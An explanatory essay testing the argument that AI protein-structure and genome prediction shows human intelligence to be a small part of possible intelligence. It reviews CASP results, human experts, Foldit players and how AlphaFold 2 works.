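# Protein structure, DNA and the limits of the human brain as a measure of intelligence

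## The argument, and the biology it uses

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each protein is a chain of smaller units called amino acids, and their order largely determines the three-dimensional shape into which the chain folds. Working out the shape from the order alone is called protein structure prediction, and biologists spent about fifty years on it. Since 2020, computer programs, above all Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, have solved a large part of the problem. Other programs now predict some of the effects of changes in DNA, the molecule in which cells store the order of the amino acids. No one has shown that a person can make either kind of prediction by thought alone.

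Some writers on artificial intelligence argue from this contrast that human intelligence must be a small part of what intelligence could be, and that machines could go far beyond it, because machines solve problems that human brains cannot solve. Whether that follows depends partly on the biology and partly on what "intelligence" and "cannot" mean.

### The argument in five steps

People usually make the argument informally, and they tend to start by challenging someone to look at a protein's sequence and say what shape the protein has. The challenger admits to being unable to do this and suspects that nobody else can, even with the best conventional software. Someone then mentions Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins, and is told that Foldit does much worse than AI systems.

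In *The best use of AI will be solving problems too difficult for humans*, a post on the blog of the company Unlearn, Fisher (2023) prints a string of 97 letters beginning AAYKVTLVTPTG, one for each amino acid in a real protein, and invites the reader to predict the fold without a computer. He says the reader can't, because the human brain has not evolved the ability. He expects the objection that this is a straw man, since nobody claims to fold proteins in their head, so he adds that the programs people designed over several decades, before the AI-based ones, never came close to AlphaFold's accuracy either. But those older programs also ran on computers. The second comparison is evidence that programs trained on data can outdo programs built from rules that people wrote down, and it is only indirect evidence about brains.

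Fisher's example string differs by one letter from the sequence of spinach ferredoxin, a small protein that holds iron and sulphur. A biochemist who knew that family of proteins might recognise it from the spacing of the letter C and recall the shape. That would be fold recognition, the task of identifying which known shape a new protein resembles, which is easier than predicting a shape nobody has seen.

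Fisher stops well short of the large conclusion. He calls AlphaFold a narrow superhuman intelligence, which does one thing and cannot recognise a picture of a cat. To get from his example to a claim about how far machines can go, the argument needs five steps:

1. Predicting a protein's shape, or a genome's effects, demands intelligence. This fails if the tasks are only a great deal of calculation, of a kind that nobody calls intelligent in a pocket calculator.
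2. No unaided person can do these tasks, where "unaided" means using the brain alone, without writing, instruments, databases, computers or other people. One person who reliably predicted unfamiliar shapes in their head would refute it.
3. Machines can do them. This would fall if the programs merely retrieved stored shapes and broke down on proteins unlike any in their training data.
4. So human abilities are a small part of possible intelligence. The inference breaks if two tasks from biology are too few, or too odd, to stand for the whole range of possible tasks.
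5. So machines can go far beyond us. Even with everything before it granted, this fails if success on separate narrow tasks does not add up to greater ability across tasks in general.

Step 1 depends heavily on how one uses a word. Steps 2 and 3 are factual claims that experiments can settle. The inference from step 3 to step 4 looks the weakest, because a single task that machines can do and people cannot is enough to show that human abilities do not cover everything, but does not show how much they leave out.

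Calculators have long multiplied large numbers faster than any person, but the argument probably uses proteins instead because people already knew how to multiply and wrote the method down for the machine to carry out quickly. Nobody had a written method for getting from a protein's sequence to its shape with comparable accuracy, and the successful programs learned theirs by training on examples. This makes proteins a better case than arithmetic for the argument, though it leaves open whether the trained program does something different in kind or just calculates on a larger scale.

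### From DNA to protein

DNA is a long chain molecule made of four kinds of unit, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. An organism's genome is its complete DNA, and the human genome has about three billion letters. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies to make a product, usually a protein.

A cell translates a gene into a protein by a simple rule. It takes the letters three at a time, and each group of three corresponds to one of twenty amino acids or to the end of the chain. There are four letters, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible groups. ATG stands for methionine, GCT for alanine and AAA for lysine, while TAA ends the chain, so ATGGCTAAATAA produces a chain of methionine, alanine and lysine. A student can memorise all 64 groups, so a patient person could turn the coding letters of a gene into a list of amino acids without any tools. Most human genes also contain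 stretches that the cell cuts out first, which makes the job harder.

That table of 64 entries gives the list of amino acids in a protein, but the list does not make the shape of the folded chain obvious. The table also applies only to the one or two per cent of the human genome that codes for protein. Some of the rest is regulatory DNA, which affects when, where and how strongly the cell uses its genes, and biologists have no such table for it.

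Determining a sequence means finding out which letters a sample contains and in what order, which laboratories do with chemistry and sequencing machines. Interpreting a sequence means working out what the letters do, such as what shape the protein will take or what will change in the body if one letter changes. Of the two, only interpretation could count as a task that demands intelligence. People cannot see the letters of DNA with the naked eye, but that is a limit of eyesight and doesn't support the argument.

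The two activities have also advanced at very different speeds. Pearce and Zhang (2021), in *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, counted more than 2.6 billion DNA and RNA sequences in GenBank, a public database, and about 200 million amino acid sequences that researchers had derived from them. They add that the amino acid sequences alone give only limited insight into what each protein does, because that depends essentially on the protein's shape.

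### Why shape matters, and how laboratories measure it

Amino acids differ in properties such as electric charge. They attract and repel one another and the water around them, and these forces make the chain fold up by itself. Reviews of the field usually credit the biochemist Christian Anfinsen with showing in 1973 that the sequence determines the final shape. If so, the sequence contains the information needed to predict the shape, which makes prediction a sensible project.

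Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* uses the example of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. Its folded chain forms a small pocket that holds a molecule containing iron. The pocket's shape lets oxygen attach to the iron and come off again when the muscle needs it. Proteins with the wrong shape can cause disease, which is one reason drug companies care about protein structure.

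Not every protein has one shape to predict. Pearce and Zhang report an estimate that roughly 30 per cent of human proteins are intrinsically disordered, meaning they may work without a well-defined structure. Some of these settle into a shape only when they bind to a partner. Such a protein may have no single correct shape, so a person or machine that fails to predict one has not necessarily fallen short.

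Laboratories measure protein structures in three main ways. For X-ray crystallography, researchers first purify the protein and look for conditions in which it crystallises, as The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains. They then fire X-rays at the crystals and calculate the atoms' positions from how the rays scatter. Nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy uses the magnetic behaviour of atomic nuclei in dissolved protein to estimate which atoms lie near one another. In cryo-electron microscopy, researchers freeze many copies of the protein in a thin layer of ice, photograph them with an electron microscope and combine the images into one three-dimensional picture.

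All of this is slow and expensive. Wuyun, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* that about 210,000 proteins have a measured structure, out of more than 250 million known sequences, or fewer than one in a thousand. The share has fallen from 2 per cent in 2004 and 0.7 per cent in 2010, according to Pearce and Zhang. Measured structures are also needed to check predictions, because a predicted shape is only a guess until someone compares it with a measurement.

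### How CASP tests predictions

That comparison is easy to get wrong, because a researcher who already knows the answer can tune a program until it produces it. The field guards against this with CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a blind test that has run every two years since 1994. In the procedure CASP (2026) describes, the organisers find laboratories that are about to finish measuring a structure and release the sequence to the entrants. The laboratories keep their measurements confidential until the entrants have submitted their predictions, which CASP calls models. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the part of the test they assess, then compare the models with the measurements. In the 2024 round, CASP16, more than 100 research groups submitted over 120,000 models for more than 150 targets.

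Entrants compete in two classes, automated servers and regular groups. Under CASP's *Registration Instructions* for the 2026 round, CASP17, a server must return its models within 72 hours of receiving the sequence, with no human intervention. CASP also calls the regular groups human or expert groups, which can mislead, because they may use any combination of human knowledge and machine methods. They usually get two weeks, though in 2024 they had three weeks for most targets. CASP's figures for the 2024 round list 161 expert groups and 48 servers.

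A "human" group in CASP is therefore a group of people using computers, often including other people's computers. CASP's *Questions and Answers* for 2024 let expert groups start from the servers' predictions if they acknowledged them. Under the 2026 edition, the organisers give everyone a large set of models three days after the second release of a target. The MassiveFold team generates these models with AlphaFold-based software, and groups can use them in the time that remains. One expert group in 2024 titled its method "Guiding Structure Prediction with Human Intuition", and "guiding" is about right for what people do in this class. When a human group beats a server, the result indicates what people can add to machine predictions when they have extra time. CASP has no class for unaided people, so none of its scores directly tests step 2, the claim that no unaided person can do the task.

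The winning entries are now far from unaided. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places in the 2026 round. The team's software ran several prediction engines side by side on an exascale supercomputer, which can perform about a billion billion operations a second, and then chose among the candidate structures.

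CASP offers much better evidence for step 3, the claim that machines can do the task. By the organisers' account, programs first predicted the correct fold for most proteins in 2018, and in 2020 many models were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. For 2024, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the prediction of single-domain folds nearly solved (a domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit) and records no missed fold among its targets. Results for other kinds of structure are less consistent, and the organisers now look for targets that the programs still predict poorly. In its 2026 call for targets, CASP advises laboratories that a structure probably isn't hard enough if the latest AlphaFold can already produce a high-quality model of it. Because the choice of targets depends partly on what machines already do well, a flat or falling average score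 doesn't necessarily mean that they have lost ability.

### The score GDT_TS

CASP's best-known score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which stands for "global distance test, total score". It runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and works out what percentage of the residues (the individual amino acids in the chain) lie within a certain distance of their measured positions. It does this for four distances, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and takes the mean:

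GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues in a chain are a little under 4 ångströms apart. If 40 per cent of the residues in a model lie within 1 ångström of the right place, 70 per cent within 2, 90 per cent within 4, and all of them within 8, the score is (40 + 70 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 75.

The formula gives partial credit. A residue within 1 ångström of its correct position counts at all four distances and gets full credit. One that is off by 3 ångströms counts only at the two larger distances and gets half, and one that is off by more than 8 ångströms gets none, however large the error. Models with quite different faults can therefore get the same score. If three quarters of a chain is almost perfect and the last quarter is far from its proper position, the percentage is 75 at all four distances, and the score is again 75. Researchers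 informally treat scores of around 90 as comparable with laboratory measurement.

A recent experiment that used this score shows how much the argument depends on which machines step 3 refers to. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) tested twelve general-purpose coding agents (AI systems that write and run their own programs) from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on targets from CASP16. The agents had fixed time budgets and could not use specialised neural networks. With access to databases of sequences and known structures, the best agent reached a mean GDT_TS of 56.9. Without the databases, the best mean was 24.1, which implies that, on average, fewer than half of the residues came within 4 ångströms of their measured positions. With databases, the agents approached the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on proteins that closely resembled a known structure, but fell below half of its score where a search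 found no match. The targets dated from 2024, so this was not a blind test in CASP's sense.

OpenAI's account of its general models is consistent with this. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, the company claims that the models match or outperform specialised ones on most of the protein tasks it tried, but it names predicting a complete structure as a clear weakness. So for now, "machines can" is true chiefly of programs built specifically to predict protein structures. That is enough for step 3, but probably not for step 5, which is about ability across tasks in general.

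### Three meanings of "cannot"

The word "cannot" in step 2 could mean several things, and people who put the argument forward rarely say which they intend.

The weakest meaning is "not alone", that a person with only a brain fails but may succeed with a notebook, a database or a computer. This is the meaning in Fisher's challenge, and as far as anyone knows it is true of predicting unfamiliar protein shapes. The evidence is mostly that nobody has done it, and that a predictor has to keep track of so many positions and forces. But "not alone" also covers many tasks that nobody finds mysterious. For example, few people can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their head, though most could do it on paper.

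A stronger meaning is "not in a lifetime". The person may write things down and follow a known procedure, but the procedure takes too long. Someone who did one multiplication every ten seconds, eight hours a day, every day for sixty years, would complete about 63 million. A modern structure prediction program does many billions for one protein. The person could do any one of those steps, so this kind of inability is a matter of speed and stamina.

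The strongest meaning is that understanding is impossible even in principle, with any tools and any amount of time. Philosophers use the term "cognitive closure" for the claim that a given kind of mind can never grasp some truths or concepts, as a dog presumably can never grasp algebra.

Step 2 is most secure when "cannot" means "not alone". Step 4, the claim that human abilities are a small part of possible intelligence, sounds most impressive when "cannot" means "not even in principle", and the informal version of the argument can shift between the two meanings unnoticed. Protein structure gives little support to the strongest reading, because people worked out what the problem was, measured the structures from which the programs learned, built the programs, and can check a predicted shape against an experiment. Any evidence from proteins that human intelligence is a small part of something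 larger would have to come from the limits on what a brain can hold and how fast it can work. The dispute would then be over whether more memory and speed make a mind more intelligent.

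## What people have achieved at predicting protein structure

The simplest test of step 2 would be to ask a biochemist to predict a protein's structure from an unfamiliar sequence without a computer. Nobody seems to have run this test under blind conditions. The evidence comes from people who predicted or built structures with some help, so in each case it matters how much of the work they did in their heads.

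### Pauling's helix

The earliest success began in 1948, when the American chemist Linus Pauling was ill in bed in Oxford. By his own later account, he passed the time by drawing a stretch of protein chain on a sheet of paper, with the atoms at roughly the right distances and angles. He then creased and turned the paper until one part of the chain could form hydrogen bonds, which are weak attractions, with a part further along. This gave him a spiral that biologists call the alpha helix. He published it with Robert Corey and Herman Branson in 1951, several years before anyone had measured a whole protein in detail, and it turned out to be one of the most common features of real proteins.

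Pauling worked with the paper and with distances and angles taken from years of X-ray measurements of small molecules. He did the reasoning himself, assuming that the atoms linking two amino acids stay in one plane and that the chain forms as many hydrogen bonds as it can. Delarue and Koehl (2018), in *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science*, write that he can be considered the father of secondary structure prediction, the task of working out which stretches of a chain form helices, which form extended strands and which do neither.

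Pauling predicted the helix without starting from a sequence. In 1948 nobody had the complete sequence of any protein, and he didn't need one because the helix depends on the backbone of the chain, which is much the same in every protein. He predicted a part that many proteins share, but not where the helices begin and end in a given protein or how they pack together.

Even predicting which parts of a protein form helices and strands was difficult from the sequence alone. Chou and Fasman worked out rules based on how often each amino acid appears in the helices and strands of measured structures. A person could apply these rules by hand. Delarue and Koehl describe the effort to refine them as "a game with moving targets". In their account, the large improvement came in the 1990s, when programs combined neural networks with the sequences of related proteins.

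### Murzin and Bateman in 1996

The strongest case for expert judgement comes from CASP2, the second round of the blind test. Alexey Murzin and Alex Bateman entered its fold-recognition section. In *Competitive Assessment of Protein Fold Recognition and Alignment Accuracy*, Levitt (1997) judged 369 predictions from 32 groups for 15 targets, without knowing who had made them. Eight of the targets had shapes unlike any known structure, so fold recognition was possible for only seven.

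For each target, entrants named one or more known folds and divided their confidence among them. They also submitted an alignment, which matches residues of the new protein to residues of the known one. Most groups used computer programs. In the usual method, called threading, a program lays the new sequence along each known fold in turn and calculates how well it fits. Murzin and Bateman made their choices by hand, relying on what Levitt calls Murzin's "unparalleled knowledge of protein structure and the associated literature".

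Four of their predictions appear in Levitt's lists of the better entries. The counts of residues are averages, which is why they include fractions.

| Target | Length in residues | The pair's confidence in a correct fold | Residues the pair aligned correctly | Best result by another group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0002 (one domain) | 186 | 100% | 26.2 | 2.5 |
| T0014 | 252 | 100% | 88.5 | 50.1 |
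| T0038 | 152 | 75% | 22.5 | 18.5 |
| T0004 | 84 | 58.5% | 10.2 | 43.0 |

Levitt's averages imply that the pair made about six predictions on the seven recognisable targets. Besides these four, about two more scored zero. So they put all or most of their confidence in a correct fold about four times out of six. They had the best alignment on three targets, more than any other group, and Levitt named them the clear winner.

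He also warned that the overall ranking was fragile. If a group gets one point for each target on which it appears among the better predictions, David Jones, who had written a threading program, wins with seven out of seven, and Murzin and Bateman get four. On T0004, a small protein that many programs recognised, they came last of the fifteen entries listed. Their advantage was greatest on T0002, where almost nobody else placed any confidence in the right fold. That may be because related proteins can keep the same shape long after their sequences have stopped looking alike. A biologist who knows what a protein does can sometimes guess its family even when comparing sequences finds no match.

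The pair had some help, since experts who worked this way used the published literature and databases such as SCOP, a catalogue of known protein structures that Murzin had helped to create. But people made the key decisions, and in 1996 the pair made them better than the programs did. They repeated their success in 2000, when much the same approach earned them the top average score for fold recognition.

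This does not refute step 2, because recognising a fold is much easier than building a new structure. A predictor recognising a fold picks from a list of known folds that already includes the correct answer, and the positions of the atoms then come from a structure that a laboratory has measured. To build a new structure, the predictor has to supply those positions without a list, and one wrong turn in the chain can put everything after it in the wrong place. For the eight CASP2 targets with new shapes, even a predictor who perfectly remembered every known protein would have found no matching fold. The alignments were also far from complete, and the pair's best, for T0014, placed about a third of the residues correctly.

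Levitt concluded from their success that automatic methods should improve if programmers could build more of this kind of knowledge into them.

### Human groups and automated servers

By the late 1990s, a good CASP score could come from a good program or from a skilled person correcting the output of a mediocre one, so biologists couldn't tell from the scores which program to use. In 1998, researchers started a parallel contest, CAFASP, which used the same targets as CASP but accepted only fully automated servers.

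One research group tried to measure the human contribution directly in CASP4, a prediction contest held in 2000. It entered twice, once with an automatic server and once with a newer version of its method that allowed human intervention. The second entry did significantly better. *What is the value added by human intervention in protein structure prediction?* (2001) reports that the most valuable single improvement was software that predicted the target's secondary structure, and that the human interventions together were "probably at least as important". This is a loose estimate by the same people who intervened, and they had also changed the program between the two entries.

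Two years later, people were still well ahead of servers. Fischer, Rychlewski and colleagues (2003), in *CAFASP3*, reproduce a ranking of human groups and servers by z-score. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a result differs from the average, and the ranking adds up each group's good ones. The best human group scored 75.9, and the best server, robetta, came tenth with 36.1. The difference was smaller on the harder targets, which had no easily found relative of known structure, where the totals were 24.3 and 14.6. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people were especially good at improving models already roughly right. People could also often tell when a protein had several domains, while most servers predicted the structure of only one.

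As in later rounds, the human groups had more time than the servers and could see all the servers' results. Most of the top twenty places went to human groups that either ran a server or used the servers' results extensively.

Expert predictors had learned to run several servers and compare the answers, because one server often succeeded where another failed. Programmers then automated this with "meta-predictors", which collected models from other servers and selected or combined the most promising. In 2002 the best of them scored about 30 per cent higher than the best independent server. Fischer and colleagues judged them comparable with the best five to ten human predictors.

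*Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) reports that by CASP7, in 2006, the accuracy of server models was approaching that of human groups. The gap had narrowed substantially over three rounds, even though human groups usually started from the servers' models. This mattered to Moult and colleagues because a human group takes too long over each protein to deal with the enormous number of known sequences.

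Well before AlphaFold, people could add less and less to the programs' predictions because the software now did some of what experts used to do by hand, much as Levitt had hoped, and not because people had become worse at the task.

### Foldit

Foldit is the example people most often raise against step 2, because most of its players are not scientists and some of their results have appeared in scientific journals. Players try to reshape a protein chain on the screen into a better structure. The score comes mainly from Rosetta, a protein-modelling program that estimates the energy of the shape. The estimate takes into account whether atoms collide, how electric charges attract and repel, and how the chain interacts with water. Lower energy means a higher score, because proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes.

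Some of the tools hold parts of the chain still, pull two parts together or cut the chain. Others rebuild a helix or a strand. With "wiggle" and "shake", the computer automatically makes many small adjustments to try to improve the score. The player decides where to intervene and which tool to use while the computer does the calculations, so nobody has to imagine the shape from the sequence. Players can also share solutions, compete on leaderboards and write scripts that run a series of moves.

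Their best-known success involved the protease of the Mason–Pfizer monkey virus (M-PMV), an enzyme the virus needs to process its own proteins. Crystallographers had grown crystals and collected X-ray data, but the data alone do not give the positions of the atoms. The detectors record the strength of each scattered ray but not its phase, which is where the wave is in its cycle. One way to recover the phases is molecular replacement, in which researchers start with a model that resembles the protein and test whether it can account for the data. The method fails if the model differs too much from the actual structure.

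Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues (2011), in *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer*, report that every attempt to solve the crystal structure of the M-PMV protease had failed, whether it used known structures of related proteases or a nuclear magnetic resonance structure of the enzyme itself. A Rosetta-based program with an outstanding record on difficult cases also failed. Foldit players then started from the magnetic resonance structure and produced more than a million models, one of which allowed the crystallographers to complete the structure. The starting models had failed largely because they had the wrong shape for a flexible loop called the flap, which was roughly correct in the players' model.

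This is a real achievement, and it is hard to dismiss as curve-fitting because Foldit did not yet show players X-ray data, so the crystals provided an independent check. It is weaker evidence that people can predict structure from sequence, because the players began with a measured structure of the same protein and improved it. Rosetta also scored every attempt, and the X-ray data showed which of their models was good enough.

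In later versions of Foldit, players fit the protein chain into an electron density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the protein's electrons are, calculated from X-ray data. This takes skill, because the map can be blurred or incomplete, but it differs from prediction because the map provides direct evidence of the shape. At first players ignored the maps because their usual strategies earned more points. They began to use them only after the developers made the fit to the map part of the score.

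*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues, 2016) describes a competition at this kind of fitting between 469 Foldit players, two trained crystallographers, 61 undergraduates and two automatic programs. All the human entrants received a density map, the protein's sequence and a prediction of its secondary structure. The protein came from yeast, and its sequence did not resemble that of any protein with a known structure. A team of players produced the best model. One of them made most of the moves, and others corrected details.

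The Foldit players won only after an adjustment. Foldit required them to model the whole chain, including disordered parts that barely show up in the map, while the other entrants could leave those parts out. After the researchers removed from the players' models whatever the best crystallographer had omitted, the top Foldit model was the best overall. It fit the data slightly better than the crystallographers' models and had the fewest collisions between atoms. The adjustment seems fair, but the groups also used different software. The crystallographers and students used Coot, which checks only local geometry, while the players had Rosetta, which accounts for the forces in a protein much more fully. Horowitz and colleagues think this probably explains part of the difference. Experts given the same scoring might have done as well.

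*Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (Petrides, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent project in which Foldit players reworked 58 poor-quality entries from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. Players submitted an average of about 80,000 solutions per puzzle. For each protein, the researchers then ran the same automatic correction program on the published model and on the best Foldit solution. After correction, the Foldit version had better overall geometry, making it more chemically plausible, in 43 of the 58 cases. Agreement with X-ray measurements held back from the fitting showed no clear trend, improving significantly in four cases and worsening significantly in four.

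Petrides and colleagues present the project as a reminder of how much human potential science leaves unused. They may be right, but their interviews with players also showed that some winning solutions came entirely from scripts and automatic tools. In those cases people contributed by writing or choosing a procedure, as the designers of prediction programs do.

### RNA in 2024

People kept a clear lead for longer with RNA. This is a close chemical relative of DNA, and cells use it to carry copies of genes, though many RNA molecules also fold up and do jobs of their own. Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, assessed entries from 65 groups for 42 targets containing RNA or DNA. All the top-performing groups were human experts. In the ranking for single molecules, CASP's *RNA Predictions Analysis* gives these totals, again from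 summed z-scores:

| Group | Type | Summed z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Vfold | human | 26.4 |
| GuangzhouRNA-human | human | 23.1 |
| KiharaLab | human | 23.1 |
| Yang-Server | server | 17.6 |

Yang-Server came fourth, ahead of most of the human groups. Twelve groups did better than the AlphaFold 3 server, which another team had entered as a baseline.

The human groups led at predicting RNA structure, but nobody yet does it well. Kretsch and colleagues mainly use the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. A score above 0.45 means roughly the right overall fold, and two laboratories that measure the same RNA at good resolution usually agree at 0.8 or better. At least one group scored above 0.45 on 21 of the 36 single-molecule targets, but 19 of those 21 resembled a known structure. For natural RNAs with no previously known structure, no prediction scored above 0.8.

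Experts seem to have gained most from information that the servers did not find or could not use. Vfold did especially well on targets with few related sequences. For some of these, the literature contained experimental results or more related sequences than an automatic search found. In the previous round, in 2022, some experts did very well on four artificial RNA structures because they could guess from the sequence what the designer had been trying to build. This looks more like insight than anything else in the CASP results, but it was insight into a person's intentions, and this kind of guess isn't possible for RNA that evolved.

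The Vfold team also had help from software. *Vfold Modeling of RNA Targets in CASP16*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, describes a series of programs that predict which parts of the molecule pair up, assemble a first three-dimensional model from known pieces and refine it by simulation. The team compared the results with AlphaFold 3's models and wrote in its slides that where the two agreed, "We are happy!" Kretsch and colleagues report that human groups increasingly use automatic methods to generate many candidates and then pick the best by hand.

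The servers are improving here too. Kretsch and colleagues compared each prediction with the most similar structure already known. This tests whether the predictor did better than a perfect search of the archive would have. Before CASP16, the servers' models were on average 0.067 worse than that structure on the 0-to-1 scale, and in CASP16 they were 0.022 better.

A later contest on the website Kaggle may have closed the gap. More than 1,700 teams entered programs to predict 43 unreleased RNA structures. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* reports that the top three programs scored within statistical error of the CASP16 winners. The winning team's program searched for similar known structures without using deep learning, so the expert skill it automated was a version of fold recognition.

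### Which "cannot" survives

Step 2 holds in its weakest sense, "not alone", though partly because nobody has tested it properly. Murzin and Bateman chose folds using knowledge that was largely in Murzin's head, and he might well have recognised some of them without a database. It would therefore be unsafe to claim that no unaided person can say anything useful about a protein's shape from its sequence. A safer claim is that nobody is known to have worked out, unaided, the detailed shape of a protein unlike any already measured. Pauling and the Foldit players are not counterexamples, because Pauling predicted a common component and the players had a computer scoring their moves.

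None of these people tried to do a program's calculations by hand, so their results leave "not in a lifetime" open.

The evidence does not support the strongest sense, "not even in principle", which says that people cannot do these things with any tools. People using programs repeatedly obtained structures that the programs had missed when run alone, and they were still doing so for RNA in 2024. The computers' arithmetic may have been essential, but people did some of these things with ordinary tools.

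## How AlphaFold predicts protein structure and where it fails

The experts who did well in the early CASP rounds usually started from a known structure. Without one, prediction seems to require searching through every shape the chain could take, which no computer could finish. AlphaFold produces accurate structures without that search.

### Why the problem looks impossible

The classic evidence that a sequence can determine a shape comes from ribonuclease, an enzyme that cuts up RNA. Vargas-Rosales and Caflisch (2025), in *The physics-AI dialogue in drug design*, recount that Anfinsen and his colleagues showed in 1961 that the enzyme could unfold, refold and work again. (The date usually given, 1973, is when Anfinsen later summarized the work.) The refolding happened in a test tube, so the rest of the cell could not have determined the shape. Many larger proteins need help from other proteins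 to fold inside a cell, so the result doesn't mean that every chain folds by itself under any conditions.

The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal, who had done similar experiments with another enzyme, pointed out in the late 1960s how strange it is that proteins fold at all. If each residue in a chain of 100 could adopt only three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A protein that tried ten trillion shapes a second would need about 10^27 years to try them all, and the universe is only about 10^10 years old. Yet many proteins of this size fold in less than a second.

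Levinthal concluded that proteins do not search at random. His count applies to random search, so it doesn't measure how difficult prediction is. Suppose a lock has 100 dials, each with three settings. If nothing happens until every dial is right, opening it could take 3^100 attempts. If each dial clicks at the right setting, 300 attempts are enough. A folding chain is somewhere in between. Its residues affect one another, so they cannot settle one by one like the dials. But when a helix forms early or two water-avoiding patches meet, the energy falls and these structures tend to stay in place. The chain moves towards its final shape through many small improvements.

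The count is equally weak evidence of human limits. There are about 3 × 10^141 possible strings of 100 letters, yet people routinely write sentences of that length without searching through the alternatives.

Computer scientists have proved a more careful version of the claim that folding is hard, using simplified models of proteins. One model treats a protein as a string of beads on a grid. Some beads avoid water and the others don't, and the best fold brings the most water-avoiding beads together. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard. A fast method guaranteed to work on every string would therefore also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many for which no one has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

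The NP-hardness proof concerns the hardest sequences that anyone could construct. Evolution has favoured sequences that fold reliably, and these may be much easier to predict than the worst case. A predictor also only has to get close to the shape that the protein actually takes, without proving that this shape has the lowest possible energy. If no fast method could find a protein's lowest-energy shape, the protein itself would presumably have trouble reaching it too. NP-hardness applies to computers as much as to people, so it can't explain why machines succeed at this task where people fail.

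### What related sequences reveal

One way to avoid a blind search is to simulate the forces between atoms and let a virtual chain fold. This should work in theory, but Wuyun and colleagues write that such simulations work only for proteins of fewer than about 100 amino acids, which rules out roughly 90 per cent of natural proteins. Small errors in the calculated forces also matter, because a folded protein is only slightly more stable than an unfolded one.

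The other way is to start from the known structure of a related protein, because proteins that share an ancestor usually have similar shapes. Pearce and Zhang trace the first published structure prediction to 1969, when a group rebuilt a wire model of lysozyme, a protein from hen's eggs, by hand to fit the sequence of a related protein from cow's milk. Programs later automated this. When the two sequences match at more than half of their positions, the predicted backbone can be within about 1 ångström of the real one. Accuracy falls sharply when less than 30 per cent of positions match.

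Related protein sequences can also contain clues about the proteins' shapes when no one has measured any of those shapes. To find these clues, researchers build a multiple sequence alignment, lining up sequences from many organisms so that matching positions share a column. They then look for columns that change together.

Suppose that positions 12 and 47 of a protein touch in the folded shape. In one organism, position 12 holds lysine (K), which has a positive charge, and position 47 holds glutamate (E), which has a negative one. The two attract. If a mutation turns the glutamate into a second lysine, they repel each other and the protein becomes less stable. Organisms with that mutation may do worse, unless another mutation turns the first lysine into glutamate and restores the attraction. After a long time, most surviving sequences have one of each. In an invented alignment of eight sequences,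 with K and E equally common at both positions, the counts might look like this:

| Position 12 | Position 47 | Expected if the positions vary independently | Found in the alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | E | 2 | 4 |
| E | K | 2 | 4 |
| K | K | 2 | 0 |
| E | E | 2 | 0 |

Mutual information is a standard measure of how well one column predicts another. For each combination of letters, it compares the observed frequency with the frequency expected by chance:

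I = Σ p(a,b) × log2 [p(a,b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here two combinations each have a frequency of 0.5, compared with the 0.25 expected by chance, so I = 2 × 0.5 × log2(2) = 1 bit. If the columns varied independently, I would be zero.

Real alignments are harder to interpret. If position 12 touches 47 and 47 touches 80, then 12 and 80 may change together without touching. Direct coupling analysis fits all the pairs at once, which helps separate direct links from indirect ones. The number of sequences matters too. With only two sequences, any two positions that differ appear to have changed together, so the pattern means almost nothing. Eight sequences from closely related species are not much better, because they may all have inherited the same few changes.

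This analysis produces a contact map, a table that marks which pairs of residues lie within 8 ångströms of each other. Wuyun and colleagues date the breakthrough in predicting these maps to 2017, when a group used a neural network with about 60 layers. The first AlphaFold, which entered CASP in 2018, also used a neural network to analyse the alignment and then ran a separate procedure to find a shape for the chain that fitted the results.

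### AlphaFold 2 step by step

AlphaFold 2 replaced most of that sequence of separate programs with one network that predicts the positions of the atoms from the alignment. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which can be divided into five stages.

**Finding relatives.** Ordinary search programs look for sequences related to the target and align them. One database they search contains about 2.2 billion protein sequences in 66 million families. If the search also finds similar proteins with measured structures, the network can use a few of those structures as templates.

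The network keeps one table for the alignment and another for pairs of residues. For a protein of 100 residues, the second table has 100 × 100 entries, each a list of numbers describing how two residues relate. A part of the network called the Evoformer updates both tables 48 times. In the invented example, the swap between K and E would change the entry for positions 12 and 47. The pair table then affects how the network compares columns of the alignment in the next round.

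The Evoformer also updates pairs of residues in groups of three, because the distances between residues have to be consistent. If residue 12 is 6 ångströms from residue 47, and residue 47 is 6 ångströms from residue 80, then residues 12 and 80 cannot be more than 12 ångströms apart. The designers arranged the calculation so that two sides of each triangle help to update the third, but they didn't impose this limit as a fixed rule.

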